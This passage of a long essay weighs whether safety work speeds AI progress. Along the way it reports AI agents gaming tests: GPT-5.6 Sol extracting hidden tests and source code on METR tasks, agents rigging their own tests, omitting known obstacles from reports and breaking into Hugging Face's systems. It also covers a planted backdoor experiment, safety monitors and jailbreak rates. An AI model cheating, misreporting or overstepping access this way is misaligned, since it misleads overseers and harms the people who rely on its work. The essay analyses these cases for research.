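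Habryka and Christiano's estimates ended up closer than their opening positions. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his estimate of $10 billion in new investment was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI and partly because the release might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both guesses about the delay cover the whole release, so RLHF's share is smaller. For his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020, Christiano made a "wild" guess of a few days.

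These are guesses by two well-informed people. Even the largest is small compared with the disagreement over forecast dates. Kokotajlo's 80% range alone covers more than three years.

Another critic in the comments argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have done RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science. This is a fair answer, but doing RLHF sooner brings forward commercial progress as well as giving safety researchers more time to build on it. He conceded that much of the follow-up safety research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for larger ones.

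He also argued that withholding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed what it could do. If so, the faster investment would later have cancelled out some of the weeks of delay gained by avoiding RLHF.

### Safety research or capability research?

The dispute over RLHF is partly about whether making a model more pleasing to users should count as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

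| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |
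| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

*Safetywashing* found that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". It makes a similar complaint about *scalable oversight* (research on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), saying the term increasingly refers to giving models step-by-step feedback and improving their performance at mathematics. This supports the idea that some safety research fed into reasoning models.

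But a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular technique does. OpenAI started InstructGPT and GPT-3 from the same pretrained model, and people strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers, while its scores on many other benchmarks were about the same or lower. Preference can therefore improve without general ability, even though people usually prefer the answers of more capable models. TruthfulQA, one of the three benchmarks behind the 130x figure, is harder to interpret because Ren and colleagues would count most of the differences between models on it as differences in capability.

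Later studies make it harder to treat safety as a single property that either tracks capability or doesn't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those meant to test the same capability tend to rank models alike. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety property, such as refusal or bias, often disagree, with correlations near or below zero. These safety benchmarks could still be good tests, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

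For AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looks at whether models that complete fewer harmful tasks are also better at recognising harmless behaviour. It finds almost no relation across its full set of models, and unstable results in small sets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in several studies recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. That fits the 2024 results, in which more capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on sycophancy. The taxonomy paper also describes preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave, so developers can't count on capability research to solve these problems.

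## What does making a model safe cost?

Making a model safe can leave it worse at other tasks, make it more expensive to run, and take staff and chips away from capability research. These effects can't sensibly be added together, because seven points lost on a set of benchmarks, 20% more compute to run a model and 6% of a research budget have no common unit. Adding them could also count the same chips twice, if a laboratory runs its monitors on compute it has already listed under safety.

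### Lost performance

InstructGPT's lower scores in reading and translation were an early example of a model losing ability in alignment training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked this kind of decline during training. The researchers mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and a simple form of RLHF. They had the model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and trained the model on those picks. As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell too.

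The researchers treated this as forgetting and tried several remedies. Most brought back some of the lost ability but gave up some of the reward. One of the simplest worked best. It averages each of the model's parameters (θ) before and after RLHF:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

An α of 0 gives the model before RLHF, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. Values in between offered a better trade-off between ability and reward than almost any other method. OpenAI had tried to limit InstructGPT's loss of ability by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training. Lin and colleagues tried something similar, with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, and it did worse than averaging the two models on two of three benchmarks.

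Reasoning models can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's open model Qwen, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The reasoning before each refusal was short and fixed in one dataset, DirectRefusal, and long in the other, SafeChain.

| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (PhD-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
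|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the model's average score by 7 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 31 and left the model worse on all three tests than Qwen was before it was trained to reason. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there amounts to three questions. But DirectRefusal's 43-point drop on the 500 questions of MATH500 can't be chance.

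Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. Some of their results suggest that the training method caused the loss of ability instead. After SafeChain training, another reasoning model, LIMO32B, scored lower on GPQA (41.4, down from 49.5), and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. When asked for "the f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B worked out the right swear word before SafeChain training. Afterward, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

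SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of a third model, DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model, by only one point, but the model's share of harmful answers also fell by less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspect the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled what this model would have written itself.

### Ways to avoid the loss

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) develops a similar idea, attributing part of the tax to making a model imitate answers it didn't write. Imitation adjusts the model at every word of the answer, including words that have nothing to do with safety. In the paper's alternative, the model writes its own answers, and training concentrates the corrections on the parts that matter for safety.

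*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another way to protect reasoning, which is to freeze the parameters that matter most for it while the model undergoes safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead starts with some imitation, then switches to reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples whose answers a program can check.

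The most striking result comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model by restricting how its weights can change. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W_new = W + s × B × A

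B has only r columns, A has r rows, and s is a scaling factor. If W is a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning can change 25 million numbers independently, while LoRA with r = 1 trains only 10,000.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had lowered s1.1-32B's score by 31 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made these models safer but less accurate. LoRA with r = 1 made them about as safe and kept their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding close to its original level. The 14B model lost a little in coding and the 8B model lost a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved.

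The researchers think LoRA works because learning to refuse is a simple change. Ordinary fine-tuning altered most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, when one was enough, and the unnecessary changes interfered with reasoning. The method failed when they tried to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions instead of its reasoning, and they did not cover jailbreaks. Teaching a model to refuse openly harmful questions may sacrifice little capability because it is a modest form of safety. Training an agent to work for hours without cheating or exceeding its permissions requires more than teaching it to refuse.

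Surveys of this research disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that a slight loss remained even with the mitigations it reviews. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming an unavoidable loss, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The LoRA results showed small losses in some tests and small gains in others, which favours the second view, since one would expect this mix if the true loss were close to zero.

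Safety concerns can also rule out whole methods. A lab might avoid training on a model's written reasoning because the model could learn to hide its plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access.

### From small models to frontier models

None of the models in these experiments had more than about 32 billion parameters, so frontier models could behave differently. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews one set of experiments in which RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. That suggests larger models lose less, although the heavy losses of s1.1-32B show that size alone doesn't protect a model from bad training.

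Canale also measured how much training it takes to bring models of different sizes up to the same safety standard. He describes this burden as

B = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model and a is a constant. If α is below 1, a model ten times larger needs less than ten times as much safety training. If α is above 1, safety training takes a growing share of any budget that rises in proportion to size.

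Existing data on a family of small models gave an α of 0.60 for training models to resist adversarial attacks, so a model ten times larger needs four times as much compute for this training. Canale then ran his own tests on Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Correcting risky attitudes had an α of 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs three times as much compute. Correcting false answers took about the same amount of compute at every size. The results for sycophancy were inconclusive.

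These figures suggest that the relative burden of some kinds of safety training falls as models grow. But they come from one researcher's pilot study, in which α rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

He also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. When he used his knowledge of the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When he trained the models without that knowledge, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. A fault that takes few examples to fix can therefore still be hard to find, and experiments that start with a known fault leave out the work of finding it.

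The academic experiments also differ from industrial practice. Safety training in *Safety Tax* took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while also improving its reasoning. A laboratory can start even earlier with the method in *Alignment Pretraining*, which adds synthetic text to the ordinary pretraining data and needs no new algorithm.

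Some laboratories could measure how much capability their own models lose to safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which have had no training to avoid harm, to generate data for its safeguards. Testing one of these against the released version on the same benchmarks would show how much capability that training removes from a frontier model. Without such a comparison, the academic results are better evidence that careless safety training can ruin a model than of how much capability laboratories' models actually lose.

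### The cost of running safeguards

Anthropic has published better figures for its *constitutional classifiers*. These are separate models that read a user's prompts and the main model's answers, and block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

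The version of constitutional classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

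A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a successor that needs much less compute. They first replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that checks both together, which caught more attacks but needed 50% more compute. Next, they added a less compute-intensive classifier as a first stage, so that the combined classifier only had to check about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the first-stage classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it generates text. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the necessary computation.

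| System | Compute, compared with the earlier classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

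If the earlier overhead was 23.7%, then 3.5% of it is 0.8%, close to the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The overhead fell more than twentyfold in a year. Protection also seems to have improved, though the last row is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

The drop in refusals is less impressive than the 87% Anthropic reports. Anthropic got that figure by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the old 0.38%, but when the researchers rebuilt the earlier system, it refused only 0.073% of requests. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

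OpenAI's newer safeguards use more compute. In August 2026, the company said it would monitor the training and testing of its most capable models, along with all use of its Astra model. According to *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, this adds about 20% to the compute for the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot with the workload. The figure is not the share of OpenAI's chips or budget that goes to alignment. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

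This overhead matters more for takeoff than the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, because it applies to training and internal research as well as customer use. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead means a lab can do only 83% as much monitored work.

The compute used by OpenAI's monitoring system may also be harder to reduce. Anthropic saved compute by starting with a probe that needs little of it and passing only suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check. OpenAI's system already works this way, with probes that detect suspicious activity inside the model and AI agents that investigate it. The agents use much of the compute, and a monitor that has to work out what a capable agent is trying to do may always need a lot.

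### Safety's share of compute and staff

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team received far less, from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. According to one source, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or very little until the final year. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI later dissolved the team.

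Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise in August 2024. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes him as committing at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This version is easier to fulfil than the original, because the 20% could include computing for filters and tests that OpenAI needed for its products anyway.

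Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise, the promised compute would quickly have become a much smaller share of its total. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. If its compute grew equally fast, 20% of its July 2023 compute would have been just over 2% of the total two years later and 0.7% after three.

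Anthropic has published a more recent estimate that safety work used 6% of AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. If safety took 6% of that $5.93 billion throughout the six months, it cost Anthropic about $360 million, or 4% of its total compute spending, which is close to the 5% assumed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

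The share of employees who work on safety could be well above 6%, because much safety research consists of designing tests and reading what models write, which depends more on people than on compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and where compute goes, but not how many employees work on safety.

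*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Its example breakdown doesn't describe any real company. Lifland wants outside auditors to check the reports, since a company could mislabel its work or run some of it on unmonitored chips. Auditors would also need to agree on what counts as safety research.

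### The costs in weeks of growth

One way to judge a compute cost is by how long a company's compute spending takes to grow enough to cover it. You's figures for the growth in compute spending are 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. At 4x a year, spending grows by 23.7% in about eight weeks.

| Cost | Size | Time for spending to grow enough to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more compute to run the model | 8 weeks |
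| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | About 1% more | 3 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% more for the work it covers | 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's safety research, July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 16 days |

These are delays in compute, and delays in capability could be shorter, since research also depends on people and ideas. An overhead that stays at the same percentage causes a fixed delay and doesn't lower the growth rate.

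Lost performance is harder to convert into time. Reasoning training raised Qwen's average score by 23 points. Safety training on SafeChain data then removed nearly a third of this gain, while training on DirectRefusal data left the score lower than before reasoning training. OpenAI had released the first large reasoning model only about six months before *Safety Tax* came out, so very roughly, a developer could lose two months of progress with SafeChain and more than six with DirectRefusal. Other models lost almost no performance when trained on the same DirectRefusal data with LoRA.

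## Does fixing reward hacking and unreliability speed up AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little human help, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Agents already do a lot of the work inside AI laboratories, but they sometimes cheat and often make mistakes. Safety researchers want to stop this because it could do serious harm. Companies that use agents for research also want to stop it, because an agent that can be left alone for a day gets more done than one that needs help every hour. This kind of safety work could therefore make AI progress faster.

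### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task's designers wanted. Agents do this partly because of how developers train them. Much of the training is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores, and a trick that passes the program's checks earns the same reward as a real solution.

METR (2026) saw several cases of reward hacking when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks in June 2026. In one task, which used hidden tests to decide whether a program worked, the model put code into its early submissions that revealed information about those tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

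Cheating does more damage than an ordinary failure because people don't know anything went wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and does 80 of them properly. If it reliably reports that it failed the other 20, people do those themselves and spend 20 hours instead of 100, a 5x uplift. If it reports the failures as successes, people have to check all 100. At a quarter of an hour per check, they spend 25 hours checking and 20 hours redoing the failed tasks, so the uplift falls to 2.2x even though the agent is just as skilled.

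### How small errors add up

A low error rate can still ruin a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single error spoils the whole task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. That would be a large gain, equal to 13 months of progress at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports for METR's original chart. The idea also fits the paper that introduced the chart, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where agents seemed to struggle more with stringing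 actions together than with the individual steps.

But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt argues that an agent general enough to keep noticing and repairing its mistakes can finish tasks of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the one before.

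The assumption of independence also fails. If every step carried the same risk, the 80% time horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's older set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a nearly elevenfold difference. Some tasks must have been much harder for the model than others of the same length, so that it failed at short ones while finishing some long ones. Making fewer slips won't help an agent with tasks that are beyond its ability.

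Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Reliability can also improve quickly, however. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that by early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

Reward hacking makes the time horizon itself hard to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up. Its estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

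| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is far beyond the task lengths that its test can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

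The same figures give a rough range for how much stopping the cheating would have improved the model's result on this test. An honest version would still have a time horizon of about 11 hours if it failed every task on which the model cheated, and over 270 hours if it solved them all. At one doubling every four months, the gain is between zero and a year and a half of progress.

Discarding the attempts where the model cheated means assuming it would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as it did on similar ones. That assumption is probably too generous, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise do. So the gain is likely to be well short of the 11 months that separate 11.3 hours from 71. To narrow the range, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with extra training against cheating, and compare their work. People would have to check the results closely,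 since a higher score could also come from cheating that is harder to detect.

### Success in real research

METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every one of them and that very few penalise mistakes. OpenAI has published figures for the tasks its own researchers give to agents, where mistakes can waste a team's chips or time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates how often agents completed these tasks on their own:

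| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The failures again don't look like independent errors accumulating at a steady rate. If they were, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time would succeed only about 21% of the time on tasks twice as long, but the October figure is 35%.

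METR finds time horizons by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success rates at different task lengths. Fitting one to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than in METR's original chart. But the same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates are very rough, because each curve rests on only two points and 16 minutes is far below the task lengths those points cover. Taken at face value, they mean that agents have got much better at long tasks but are still nearly as likely to fail at short ones.

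Naam bases his criticism of the forecasts on the 80% horizon. He puts it at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Estimates that infer the horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. He reckons the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long.

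Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who already knows the code might finish it in as little as a tenth of the time. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave OpenAI and Google about three or four times short of the estimates. In spring 2026, Greenblatt put the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies at a factor of two or three, and thought it wasn't growing rapidly.

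Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. On the rough curves above, OpenAI's agents nearly kept pace with METR's trend at 50% but fell far behind at 80%. The 50% figure is more relevant if a person can quickly tell when an agent has failed and try again. The 80% figure matters more for work that people want to hand over completely, such as the work of an automated coder.

The forecasters had answered some of this criticism before Naam made it. As he acknowledges, *AI 2027* warned that benchmark task lengths might differ a lot from real ones. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a forecasting tool, partly because no horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives more weight to uplift. Its case for fast progress also rests on wider comparisons, which had increasingly supported it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025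 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first found that progress on measurable quantities was at 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% in July.

In October, Benjamin Todd, who made one of the charts Naam criticises, reviewed how forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concluded that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little progress, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. METR's investigation of Anthropic also suggests that progress wasn't overhyped. It estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

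Even if agents are as unreliable as Naam says, they can still speed up research a great deal, because researchers can choose which tasks to give them and discard failed work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against forecasts of full automation than against forecasts of a large speedup. The evidence also suggests that more reliable agents would be very valuable, since current ones are useful despite failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks people give them.

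### Tasks that agents can check themselves

Agents do far better when they can easily check their own work. Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easy checks and little need for new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On such a task, an agent can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project.

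Checks that are easy to run also help developers train the agent, but Greenblatt thinks the agent gains more from being able to check its own work as it goes. This makes honesty useful in practice, because an agent that rigs its tests so that they no longer reveal mistakes can spend weeks improving a program that doesn't work.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person three to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. They often treated the work as finished too early, and he had to remind them of their priorities.

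He saw similar faults when he used agents for safety research. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task. Better prompts and *scaffolding*, the software that organises an agent's work, fixed some of this, but he still lost a lot of productivity to what he calls "mundane misalignment", such as agents not doing all that he asked. His biggest problem was their poor judgement about what to do and whether a result was any good. He suspects that some of their apparent stupidity is due to misalignment or badly designed training. If he is right, alignment work could also improve their judgement, though getting them to stop cutting corners would not be enough.

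Most AI research is harder to check than these software projects. It usually needs expensive experiments, or judgement to plan them and interpret the results. METR's November 2026 tests included work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

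Even a task with a numerical score can be hard to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. A laboratory that had accepted the earlier results would have based further experiments on improvements that did not exist, even though no agent had cheated.

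OpenAI's results vary by type of work, but ease of checking doesn't explain all the differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A program can test code more easily than it can judge a written summary, yet agents did better at communication. Perhaps researchers accept an adequate summary more readily than code that has to run fast and without faults. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

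### Could alignment become the bottleneck?

The faults in today's agents could matter more over time if skill improves faster than trustworthiness. Brendan Halstead argued in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast that extra skill may do little to make up for poor alignment, so coding uplift could grow more slowly once companies become "alignment bottlenecked".

As an extreme example, suppose a laboratory's agents have the skill to do 60% of its coding, but its staff trust them with only 50%. The agents then do half the work, and the uplift is 2x. If their skill rises to 90% but trust stays the same, the uplift is still 2x. If trust also rises to 90%, the uplift becomes 10x. In this example, safety work that earned more trust would speed up the laboratory, but more skill alone would not.

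Greenblatt's experience suggests that the relationship is less rigid in practice. When agents stopped too early, he used software to keep them working, and he made up for their poor judgement by having them do a project more thoroughly. Skill and extra computing can compensate for some unreliability, especially when the agent can test its own work. They probably help much less when detecting a plausible but wrong result takes an expensive experiment.

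OpenAI's latest models give some support to the idea that alignment is improving more slowly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews the company's safety report on them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. On most alignment tests, it and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A manager who reads a report with such omissions can't tell which results need checking. This is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only one step in one company's series of models.

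At Anthropic, however, METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Judgement is also not falling behind everywhere. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to account for several things the model leaves out, one of which is the possible alignment bottleneck.

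### Would companies fix these faults anyway?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents honest and reliable. Customers who pay for working software will object to a program that only passes its tests, and the companies use their own agents heavily. If product teams would fix reward hacking anyway, safety research deserves little credit for any resulting speedup.

This objection is strongest for faults that users notice. An agent that crashes or leaves a program half finished annoys users immediately. An agent that omits an obstacle from its report may look better, at least for a while, so customers put less pressure on the developer to fix that fault. Neither commercial pressure nor safety researchers had eliminated either kind of fault by November 2026, when OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models, so the releases don't show that safety teams would fix them faster.

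A developer in a hurry could also make the problem worse, because the quickest remedy is to penalise whatever cheating people detect, and this could teach a model to cheat in ways they don't detect. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model to make its written reasoning look good, because this reduces the pressure on the model to conceal what it intends to do. A company that only wanted cleaner-looking results would have less reason to avoid such training.

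Safety work probably contributes most by finding faults that customers can't see and by checking whether a fix removed them or only hid them. OpenAI is putting more labour into safety and alignment research, where documented work rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The growth sped up after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of the increase was therefore a response to the accident, not just to demand for better products.

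Safety research deserves credit only for the time it saves when product teams would eventually have fixed a fault anyway, as with RLHF. If they would never have found the fault, the gain from fixing it lasts as long as the fault would have.

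## Does weak oversight slow AI research done by AI?

A laboratory can safely build on an AI agent's results only after someone has checked which ones are right. If checking is slow, faster agents mostly add to the backlog of unchecked work. Better oversight, meaning quicker and more reliable ways to judge an AI's work, would then speed up research as well as make it safer. This argument assumes that laboratories wait for the checks, and some evidence suggests that people often don't.

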